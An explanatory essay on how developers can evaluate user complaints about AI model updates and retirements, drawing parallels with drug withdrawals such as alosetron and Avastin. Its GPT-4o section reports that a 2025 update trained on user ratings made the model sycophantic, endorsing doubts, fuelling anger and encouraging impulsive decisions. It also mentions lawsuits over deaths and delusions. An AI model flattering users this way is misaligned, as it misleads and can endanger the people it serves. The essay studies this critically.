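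The averages combine patients with different patterns of symptoms. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) describes some who had symptoms all year, with or without tablets, others whose old symptoms never came back, and some who felt equally ill on the statin and the placebo. One participant may have had a true reaction to the statin. A similar trial of 200 patients, StatinWISE, also found no significant difference between statin and placebo, but it had no months without tablets, so it couldn't separate the nocebo effect from symptoms that were always there.

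SAMSON tested one statin at one dose, only in people whose symptoms began quickly, and it excluded anyone who had had a dangerous reaction. The researchers also had to change their main measure. They had planned to calculate the ratio separately for each person, but some participants felt no worse, or even better, with the statin than with no tablets, so the calculation divided by numbers that were near zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with an interval too wide to be useful (−62 to 67). They reported this result, then calculated a single ratio from everyone's scores combined.

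### Replaying conversations on both versions

A developer that has snapshots of both versions can test a claim that an update made the replies colder.

The developer should first define the claim, because "colder" could mean shorter replies, fewer questions, less mention of what the user said earlier or more advice to see a therapist. It should ask the people who complained what they mean and write down the measures before looking at any results. Otherwise, it could pick a measure that didn't change.

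The next step is to retrieve, with consent, the conversations that people complained about and a random sample of others. A test that uses only the developer's standard questions may miss the situations where users noticed a difference. The developer also has to restore the saved instructions, memories and settings that were active at the time.

Replaying a whole conversation with a new version is difficult because each user message after the first responds to the chatbot's previous reply. If the new version replies differently, the user's next message may no longer make sense. The simplest solution is to keep the real conversation up to a certain point and have both versions write only the next reply. But the new version may then imitate the old replies in the conversation, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. In a second test, a person or another AI model can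 play the user and respond to each version as the conversation develops.

Each version has to answer many times, since its replies vary by chance. Suppose that 60% of the old version's replies end with a question and 50% of the new version's do. With 20 replies from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so the test would probably miss the change. With 1,000 replies from each, the margin is about 4 points.

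The developer also needs many different conversations. If it uses *k* conversations and gets *n* replies to each from both versions, the variance of the average difference in their scores is

*B*²/*k* + *W*²/(*kn*)

where *B* measures how much the true difference varies between conversations, and *W* measures the chance variation in the difference between one old reply and one new one. If *B* is 1 point and *W* is 2 points, 14 conversations with five replies each give a standard error of 0.36 points. Increasing the replies to 1,000 per conversation reduces it only to 0.27. Using 140 conversations with five replies each reduces it to 0.11, with a twentieth of the computing.

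Raters should see the replies in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Some of the raters should be people who complained, because an outsider may not notice differences that a daily user would. The developer could show each of these users 20 pairs of replies to their own old messages and ask which reply in each pair came from the version they miss. Someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right.

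Suppose that 100 people take this test. Twelve get 17 right, while the other 88 average ten, as they would by guessing. The overall score is only 54%, but the twelve high scores are strong evidence that some users can tell the versions apart, because fewer than one person in 100 would be expected to reach 16 by chance. As with the average absorption of Levothyrox, the overall score doesn't describe every individual. The developer should test those 12 people again with new pairs to check that they weren't just lucky.

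### Testing the effect on users

Even if users can recognise a version, the developer needs a trial with volunteers to show whether it made anyone ill. SAMSON's three kinds of months suggest a design. In some weeks, participants know they have the old version. In other weeks, they know only that they may have either version, and the developer assigns one at random. The scores below are invented.

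| What the participant knows | Version in use | Average distress, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the old version | Old | 20 |
| It could be either | Old | 32 |
| It could be either | New | 34 |

Here, uncertainty about the version raises distress by 12 points, and the new version adds only 2 more. The developer might help these users more by telling them clearly which model they have than by changing the new one. If the scores were instead 20, 21 and 34, the new version would be the main problem.

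Blinding is harder with models than with tablets, because a regular user may recognise a model within a few sentences. The developer should ask participants to guess which version they have and check whether those who can't tell are also affected. Participants must agree in advance to not being told which version they have, and be free to stop at any time. People in crisis shouldn't take part, as SAMSON excluded people with dangerous reactions. The trial may also need to run for longer than a few weeks, since attachment builds up slowly.

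### Did newer GPT models lose their empathy?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, users campaigned to keep it, and many described its successors as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested part of this claim by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the user treats the chatbot as a companion. Each had ten user messages, which were the same for every model. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, three of which appear here.

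| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

Overall, the empathy scores did not differ significantly. In the mental health conversations, the newer models scored slightly but significantly higher (*p* = 0.023), the opposite of what users claimed. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and more willing to give advice classed as unsafe under the scoring rules.

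The models differed most at particular moments. In a conversation where a 17-year-old talks about self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Few users would have complained about the warning signs GPT-4o missed, because a person in crisis would struggle to notice them.

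Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in safety behaviour as a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remember its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody asked users what they remembered. They respond that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation, which is plausible but untested.

The study does not settle whether the complaints are accurate. The first author owns the company that runs the automated judge, and no one has yet checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. Style can also sway AI judges. The paper cites an experiment in which apologetic wording changed such judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

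The median empathy score was 9 for all three models, close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. The statistical test also didn't account for the models having answered the same 14 conversations, and this omission makes small differences harder to detect. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the models are equal.

The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and many paying subscribers who lost GPT-4o would have moved to a larger model. The scripted user couldn't react to a disappointing reply, and the models had no memory of earlier conversations, which may be a large part of what daily users value. The scoring rules define "empathy" as recognising and acknowledging feelings, so a model could score 9 and still lack the humour or familiar turns of phrase that someone missed.

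The study is good evidence that GPT-5-mini still acknowledges feelings in a short conversation with a stranger. It doesn't show whether long-term users lost something else.

### When users were right and the tests were wrong

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes these faults.

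One of the three faults sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected few requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", meaning that if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third disrupted how the system chose the next word.

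The mixture of symptoms didn't point to a single cause. The programmer Simon Willison's blog post about the faults, *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its evaluations had missed them. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily examine the answers people were complaining about.

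Even after Anthropic understood the main causes, it was still learning how far they extended. On 12 September, it added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Five days later, it declared the incident over.

In a similar case in 2026, users complained for a month about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models themselves.

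| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code reasoned less by default, to save time | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of replies | Worse code | 20 April |

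Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints again looked inconsistent. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. A separate change had hidden the March bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The new instruction had passed weeks of testing, and engineers found the damage only when they removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

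Users were right that the tool had got worse, but that doesn't confirm every explanation they gave. In both years, Anthropic denied degrading its models on purpose. Fortune (2026) also quotes the company as saying that computing power is scarce across the industry and that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. But the company made the 4 March change deliberately. Its internal tests had shown that the new setting gave much faster answers with slightly lower intelligence, and it had told users about the setting in the tool.

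Both accounts come from the company that made the mistakes. They can't show how often such complaints are right, because a developer that investigates and finds nothing is less likely to publish a detailed report. But they do show that when evaluations find no problem, that is a weak reason to dismiss a rise in complaints.

Replay tests can also miss faults outside the model. If Anthropic had compared saved copies of its models in a separate test system, it might have found no difference, because the faults were in the servers, settings and instructions around the models. A developer has to send the conversations through the same systems that its users reach, and keep dated copies of those systems as well as the model.

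### What nobody can test after a model is gone

One suspicion Venning checked was that phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant, damaged the liver. The manufacturer withdrew the drug, probably for good reason, and after that nobody could verify the reaction. Retiring a model creates the same problem, but the developer can avoid it by keeping a copy.

Outside researchers can't get the version of GPT-4o they would most need to check what users say they lost. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) explains that OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT several times. In March 2025, OpenAI said programmers could use the newly updated version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed snapshot it offers is from 20 November 2024. OpenAI may have kept a copy of the later version, but it has not provided a snapshot of it. Keeman and Keeman identify the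 model they tested only as GPT-4o, without a date, so it isn't clear whether they tested the version those users missed.

Rerouting also makes it harder to tell whether a model change caused what users describe. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who thought they were confiding in GPT-4o might have received the most important replies from another model.

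If the log doesn't record which model wrote each reply, a replay could give the wrong answer even with a perfect snapshot. Suppose the service routed all of a user's messages about a bereavement to a second model, whose replies upset the user. The developer replays those messages on the GPT-4o snapshot, finds the replies kind and concludes that the complaint is unfounded, even though GPT-4o never answered those messages. Routing also makes comparisons between groups unreliable, because the people counted as GPT-4o users received the other model's replies when they were most distressed.

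Before retiring a model, a developer should therefore save the exact version that users had, along with its instructions, settings and routing rules, and let outside researchers test it under supervision. A developer that won't allow this can at least have the old model answer several thousand varied conversations many times each, and publish the answers that contain no private information. Researchers could then compare a later model's answers with these, but they couldn't test the old model on anything new.

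## Testimony of benefit: drugs that patients fought to keep

When a developer announces that it will retire a model, some users say the model helped them and ask the company to keep it. Drug regulators have received similar pleas from patients about to lose a medicine.

Drug reporting forms have no place for accounts of benefit because companies have to prove a drug's benefit in controlled trials before they sell it. Improvements are also expected, so they don't stand out among reports the way a rare injury does. Patients who want to keep a drug therefore write letters and speak at hearings, where nobody asks them the questions on a reporting form. AI developers don't have to prove a benefit before release, so there may be no trial to compare with users' testimony.

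### Who is left to say that a drug worked

People who did badly are mostly missing from testimony of benefit, because some have died and those who stopped taking the drug early have little reason to defend it. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reports a median survival of 18 to 24 months for metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. With a median of 24 months and a constant death rate, a quarter of patients would be alive after four years and about 6% after eight, even if a new drug did nothing for them. A woman who has taken the drug for eight years may believe that it saved her life, but some women would have lived that long without it.

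Patients also credit a drug with improvements that would have happened anyway. Wolfe and Stolley's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* cites a review of 27 trials of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic disorder that causes abdominal pain and diarrhoea or constipation. A median of 47% of patients improved on a placebo, and the drugs' median advantage over placebo was 16 percentage points. These figures suggest that about 63 of every 100 patients on a drug would improve, but 47 of them would have improved on a placebo too. About three-quarters of the patients who improved would therefore be wrong to credit the drug, and none of them could tell whether they were in that group.

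Campaigns then choose the strongest stories. Before a 2011 hearing on the cancer drug Avastin, The Cancer Letter predicted that nearly all the patients' testimony would be positive. HealthWorks Collective reported from the hearing that most of the women who spoke called themselves "super-responders", unlike most others on the drug. A dozen such speakers would make the same impression whether they were the only super-responders or a few among thousands.

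### Alosetron: withdrawn and brought back

The FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, in February 2000 for women with IBS whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Reports soon arrived of ischemic colitis (bowel damage from reduced blood flow) and of constipation so severe that it blocked or ruptured the bowel. Some patients died. On 28 November, FDA officials met the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, which withdrew the drug later that day.

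Many patients wrote to the FDA to object. Woodcock replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) that the agency had offered to let the company keep selling the drug under restrictions, but the company had chosen to withdraw it. The sociologists Davis and Abraham later studied internal FDA documents and found that the company did not consider restricted sales commercially viable (*The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture*, 2011).

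In April 2002, an FDA advisory committee considered the drug's return. Roberts (2002), in *FDA Advisory Committee for Lotronex*, presented an online survey of 485 current and former users on behalf of a patient group. Of those users, 59% reported no side effects, 25% reported constipation and 1% reported ischemic colitis. In a second survey, 96% of people with IBS said they would sign a consent form to get the drug.

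The first survey was better evidence than a set of success stories because it also counted people the drug had harmed. Its 1% rate of colitis is of the same order as the rate in a large trial that Wolfe and Stolley cite, in which 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron developed colitis within 24 weeks, compared with none of 899 on other treatment. But the survey could not include people who had died, and it may have missed people who stopped taking the drug early and left the online group. At the hearing, patients who said the drug had transformed their lives dominated the testimony, and nobody who had nearly died of colitis spoke.

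The patients knew well what the illness did to them and what relief would be worth. In *Testimony to FDA April 23, 2002*, Norton (2002) told the committee that a quarter of respondents to her foundation's survey had lost control of their bowels. In another foundation survey, fewer than a third of the 350 respondents were satisfied with their treatments. Norton acknowledged that those 350 people came from the foundation's database and might not represent everyone with IBS.

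The patients could not know whether alosetron had caused their improvement, or how large a risk they were accepting. The manufacturer put the risk of colitis at one in 700, while an FDA epidemiologist put it at one in 182 over 24 weeks. Nobody could predict who would get it. A patient's willingness to sign a consent form shows that she accepts some risk, but not that she would accept a risk as large as either estimate.

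Even so, the patients' accounts helped the FDA see two groups. In a letter to patients, *Lotronex Information* (2002), the agency distinguished former users with severe disease who had responded well from people who had never taken the drug. Many in the second group might have mild IBS and would face the same danger for a modest benefit.

In June 2002 the FDA (2002) allowed alosetron (Lotronex) back on the market for women with severe IBS and diarrhoea whom conventional treatment had not helped. Doctors had to enrol in a programme before prescribing it. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), the agency had never before let a drug return after a safety withdrawal, and an FDA official said strong demand from patients had prompted the decision.

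Stolley, who had worked on the drug as an FDA consultant, predicted that it would injure more people and that the company would have to withdraw it again. It did injure more people. In 2004, Public Citizen's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* described eight new reports of colitis among an estimated 9,365 patients, and noted that 20% of the doctors prescribing the drug had not enrolled. But the company did not have to withdraw it again. The FDA loosened the restrictions in 2016 and, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, ended the special programme in 2023. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* explains that reports of these harms had been stable since 2002, and that the rate of colitis in health data from 2016 to 2020 matched the rate on the label. The label still carries a prominent warning.

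Later research also supported patients' accounts of the benefit. *Randomised clinical trial* found that alosetron improved quality of life and reduced restrictions on daily activities in women with severe IBS and diarrhoea. *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome* estimates that overall symptoms improve in one extra patient for every four who take the drug, and that about one in 800 develops colitis. Among 800 patients, that means about 200 extra improvements and one case of colitis. Bringing the drug back looks like the right decision for severely ill women who know the risk, but trials were needed to show that the benefit was real.

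### Bevacizumab: approval revoked

In February 2008, the FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin), already used for other cancers, to treat metastatic breast cancer. This was an accelerated approval, which gives patients a promising drug early, on condition that the company confirms the benefit in further trials. It relied on the E2100 trial, in which adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed tumour growth but did not significantly lengthen lives. Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, found much shorter delays.

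| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Extra median time before the cancer grew or the patient died |
|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months |

None of the trials showed that women who took Avastin lived longer. Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer drug office, said the drug caused the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of the trial patients. Its other dangers included strokes, bleeding and holes in the stomach or intestine. In December 2010 the FDA proposed to revoke the breast cancer approval, and the manufacturer, Genentech, asked for a hearing.

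Patients testified for two hours at that hearing in June 2011. One of them, Crystal Hanna, was a 35-year-old mother of two whose doctors had diagnosed advanced cancer a year earlier. *Avastin Pits Breast Cancer Patients Against FDA Experts* (Salahi, 2011) reports that she was certain she would have died without the drug. *Avastin Sets New Tone for FDA Debates* (Goldberg, 2011) describes seven women standing in silence with their hands locked together as the advisers voted. One had taken Avastin for eight years and held up photographs of her travels. The committee voted 6–0 against keeping the approval.

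Hanna knew that her cancer had not progressed, what another year with her children was worth to her and which side effects she would accept. But she could not know what would have happened without Avastin. As Pazdur pointed out, women took it with chemotherapy, so outside a controlled trial it was very hard to tell which drug had helped.

But the trials did not prove the super-responders wrong. Suppose Avastin gives 5% of patients two extra years and does nothing for the rest. Average survival would rise by only 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months, which a trial with several hundred patients could easily miss. Researchers would have a better chance of finding such a group by comparing how many women in each arm were still alive after several years. Pazdur accepted that some patients might benefit, but the data did not show that such a group existed or how doctors could recognise its members in advance.

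The trials were also poorly designed to check what patients said about symptoms. Most of the women had few or no symptoms when they enrolled, and the researchers did not record symptoms caused by the cancer's progression. A woman who said that Avastin had eased her pain was therefore describing something the trials had hardly measured. An oncologist who testified for Genentech said she prescribed the drug for patients who needed fast relief from severe pain. FDA officials replied that no trial had shown an improvement in quality of life. That is true, but it does not show that there was no improvement.

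Genentech asked to keep the approval while it ran a new trial with 480 patients. The trial would test Avastin with paclitaxel again and look separately at women with high levels of the protein the drug blocks, who might be the super-responders. The company planned to run this trial whatever the FDA decided. John Jenkins, who headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, objected that companies could keep unproven drugs on sale for years by promising one more study.

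The two sides also disagreed about what the earlier trials were supposed to show. Pazdur wrote that the FDA had told Genentech to confirm a delay in progression as large as the one in E2100. Genentech's lawyer said the agency had asked only for a delay and evidence that survival was no worse, and had added the size requirement after seeing the results. If the two sides had agreed in writing in 2008 on how long the delay had to be, they would have avoided this argument.

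The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer on 18 November 2011, as PBS NewsHour's *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011) reports. Avastin was still on sale for other cancers, so doctors could legally prescribe it for breast cancer. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* notes that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would keep paying for it, although private insurers might refuse to cover a treatment that cost about $88,000 a year. This outcome fits the principle in the FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) that the agency decides for the whole population of patients while doctors decide with each individual.

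### Relyvrio: approved, then withdrawn

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills within a few years. In 2022, after patients campaigned for it, the FDA approved Amylyx's ALS drug Relyvrio. According to *Addendum* (2024), the approval relied on a mid-stage trial in which the drug slowed the loss of physical abilities.

A larger trial followed, with 664 participants over 48 weeks. *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option* reports that the drug did no better than a placebo. Amylyx had promised in 2022 to withdraw Relyvrio if this happened, and announced the withdrawal on 4 April 2024, a month after the results. In the Avastin case, 16 months passed between the advisers' first vote for removal and the final decision.

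People with ALS could judge better than anyone how much a few more months of speaking or walking would mean to them. They could also reasonably decide to take a drug that might not work, since they had little time to wait for proof. But ALS progresses at different speeds in different people, so a patient whose decline seemed to slow on Relyvrio could not know how fast it would have been without the drug. Even a controlled trial had produced misleading results, and one person's experience is much weaker evidence than a trial.

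From the day of the announcement, no new patients could start the drug, but Amylyx (2024) offered it free to people in the United States and Canada who were already taking it and wanted to continue. The ALS Association, a patient organisation, praised both decisions in a statement to Healio (2024).

Patients and insurers paid a great deal for early access to Relyvrio, which had sales of more than $380 million in 2023 and then failed its main test. The first trial did find an effect, so a critic went too far in a press release, quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2024), which said that the company had made large profits from a worthless drug for which there had never been any evidence. If a company supplied such a drug at cost until the larger trial ended, patients could take the same chance for less money.

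### How the FDA turns testimony into data

Testimony that could have helped a regulator sometimes comes too late to be useful. *Good and Bad Patient Involvement* (Edwards, 2019) gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually weakens boys' muscles until they can no longer walk. The drug's trial measured walking and found no benefit. At the hearing, families said the drug had helped patients feed themselves or hold a book. If the company had asked them before the trial, it could have measured those abilities. The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 against its reviewers' advice, so patients got the drug without reliable evidence about the benefits their families had described.

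The FDA's patient-focused drug development programme tries to collect such information earlier and more systematically. It began with 24 meetings, each about one disease, at which patients described their worst symptoms and the failings of existing treatments. The agency learned a lot from them but couldn't tell whether the speakers were typical. After Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, the FDA planned a series of guidance documents on better methods. Edwards explains that researchers should first define the population they want to study and choose a representative sample. They should then ask neutral questions about what matters most to the people in it, and turn the answers into measures that a trial can use.

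Such a measure might be a questionnaire about bowel urgency or the ability to hold a book. Researchers validate it by checking, for instance, that scores change when a patient's condition changes and otherwise stay steady. They can then use it in a randomised trial to test whether the drug improves what patients said they cared about.

A preference study estimates how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Researchers show each participant pairs of imaginary treatments and ask which they would choose. They use these choices to estimate how much weight people give to relief (*b*) and to each extra case of harm per 1,000 patients (*r*). The highest risk that an average participant would accept for that relief is *b*/*r* extra cases per 1,000 patients.

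If relief from urgency had a weight of 1.2 and each extra case of colitis per 1,000 had a weight of 0.4 (both numbers are invented), patients would on average accept up to 3 extra cases per 1,000 in exchange for relief. Alosetron would exceed that limit at the rate of 5.5 per 1,000 in the trial that Wolfe and Stolley cite, but not at the later estimate of one in 800, or 1.25 per 1,000. The average may also combine one group that would accept 10 cases per 1,000 with another that would accept none, which is a reason to offer the drug with restrictions instead of making one decision for everyone. The study can't show whether the drug relieves urgency.

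Before retiring a model, a developer could run a similar study by asking a random sample of users to choose between, say, a warmer model that more often agrees with false beliefs and a cooler one that corrects them. But people may underestimate a risk that affects their own judgement, because a user whom the warmer model has convinced of something false will not count that as a harm.

### What testimony of benefit can justify

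Testimony that can't establish efficacy may still justify restricted access, a slower withdrawal or a trial. The first two are justified if some people are suffering badly, have few alternatives and understand the danger. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in 2025 turned out to be a slower withdrawal. Credible accounts of a large benefit also give researchers a reason to run a trial, as Genentech proposed to do for Avastin.

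In *NCHR Testimony at FDA on Avastin*, Zuckerman also spoke for women who had died or suffered strokes. She supported the FDA's decision, but wanted Genentech to give the drug free to women who were doing well on it and study why they were. She also warned that if patients' protests made it impossible to reverse an early approval, the FDA would become less willing to grant early approvals.

A developer could close an old model to new users and keep it for existing ones until a fixed date. If it has to move people off the model in stages, it could choose at random who moves first, then compare them with those who keep the model for two more months to see whether losing it affected people's sleep or loneliness. The developer should not extend access if the model is putting people in serious danger, especially people who don't recognise the danger or have not agreed to it. It would have to decide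 separately how strong the evidence of harm must be.

Critics object, with good reason, that such concessions reward the best-organised patients. Edwards cites a study in which at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from the drug industry. Alosetron's manufacturer openly funded Norton's foundation. To win approval for flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, the company Sprout funded a campaign that accused the FDA of sexism and paid for patients to travel to the hearing. The FDA approved the drug on the third attempt, although Sprout had presented no new evidence that it worked. People injured by a drug seldom have a sponsor to fund such a campaign, and those killed by it cannot take part in one.

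A campaign should be able to prompt an investigation but not decide its result. The Avastin campaigners got two hours to testify and still lost every vote. A regulator or developer can also offer temporary access to everyone in the same position, whether or not they wrote in, and ask speakers to disclose who funded their campaign. It should put as much effort into finding people who stopped using the product as campaigners put into finding people who love it.

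This doesn't fully answer the objection, because investigations take time and money, and organised groups will still get theirs first. A developer can reduce that advantage by surveying a random sample of users before retiring any model, including those nobody has campaigned to save.

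## GPT-4o: organized reports of benefit and harm about one model

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it published one usage figure and no survey of the people who would lose the model. Two groups had already spoken publicly about it. People posting from thousands of social media accounts were campaigning to keep GPT-4o, while families and former users were suing over deaths and delusions that they blamed on it.

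### From release to retirement

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default model for 451 of them, according to Wu.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | An update makes the model much more flattering |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default and most users lose GPT-4o |
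| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that another model may answer sensitive or emotional messages |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Two people who describe "GPT-4o" may therefore have used versions that behaved differently.

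### The update that users liked in tests

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

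The tests before release mostly gave good results. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions as evidence against the favourable results. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

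A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely. People who enjoy being told they are right will give a high rating to an answer that agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem with Claude, whose users tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and users' feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Feedback after the release helped to expose a fault that users' ratings had helped to create. Unlike a rating, which records whether someone liked one answer, a complaint can describe a pattern across many answers.

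Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes two OpenAI staff members who explained the cause differently. A model designer blamed the instructions that OpenAI had launched with the update, while the head of model behaviour said the company had used feedback with too little nuance. Both may be right, since instructions and training each affect a model's answers.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle changes. The episode is strong evidence about a version that most people used for only a few days, but weaker evidence about the versions before and after it. OpenAI's concern continued after the rollback. In August 2025, as Wu notes, the company listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

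### What the campaign and OpenAI said

In its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the #keep4o movement, which campaigns to keep the model, calls GPT-4o a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people, such as autistic people, who often find the world hard to navigate. Campaigners also say it helped users with teaching, a doctorate, running a business and writing again after an injury. They object to the words "addiction" and "delusion", and say the model improved many users' relationships with other people. In their view, OpenAI advertised GPT-4o as a companion and then treated attachment to it as an illness.

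The campaigners also accuse OpenAI of breaking promises. According to the press release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged plenty of notice before any future retirement. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and answered "yes" when a user asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting. OpenAI then gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. The campaigners say that no newer model is an equal replacement. They demanded that OpenAI return GPT-4o to ChatGPT, apologize publicly and release the model's weights so that others could run it.

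By May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) had narrowed its proposal to a paid add-on that would give access to an unchanging GPT-4o with a daily usage limit. Like alosetron's return under restrictions, this would serve a small group without making the product the default.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, especially work on creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said it had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. The announcement does not give safety as a reason for the retirement.

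The complaint about notice is the easiest to check, because the dates are public. In October, an OpenAI executive said the company had no plans to retire the model. That was not a promise to keep it, but 15 days' notice is short for someone who has built a business around it. The complaint that OpenAI rerouted conversations secretly is only partly right. Wu points out that the company had announced on 2 September 2025 that it might send some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. But users could not tell from a general announcement which model wrote a particular reply.

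Whether the newer models are equal replacements depends on what users valued. Keeman and Keeman found no overall loss of empathy in short scripted conversations, but their test could not assess a working relationship built over a year.

### Counting people as well as posts

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each.

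A few very active accounts can write a large share of the posts in a smaller collection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 of the posts, or 28%, and one of them wrote 79. Another 208 accounts posted only once. The number of accounts is only a rough count of people, because one person can have several accounts and Lai did not exclude organisations or automated accounts.

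In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) instead searched for general reactions to the model's removal, mostly on X. The study covers 150 posts from the first 48 hours, about half in Japanese and half in English.

| Study | Period | Posts | Accounts | Posts about attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 8–9 August 2025 | 150 | Not stated | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts |
| Lai | 6–14 August 2025 | 1,482 | 381 | 27% |
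| Wu | August 2025 to March 2026 | 61,846 | 6,270 | 15% of posts clear enough to classify |

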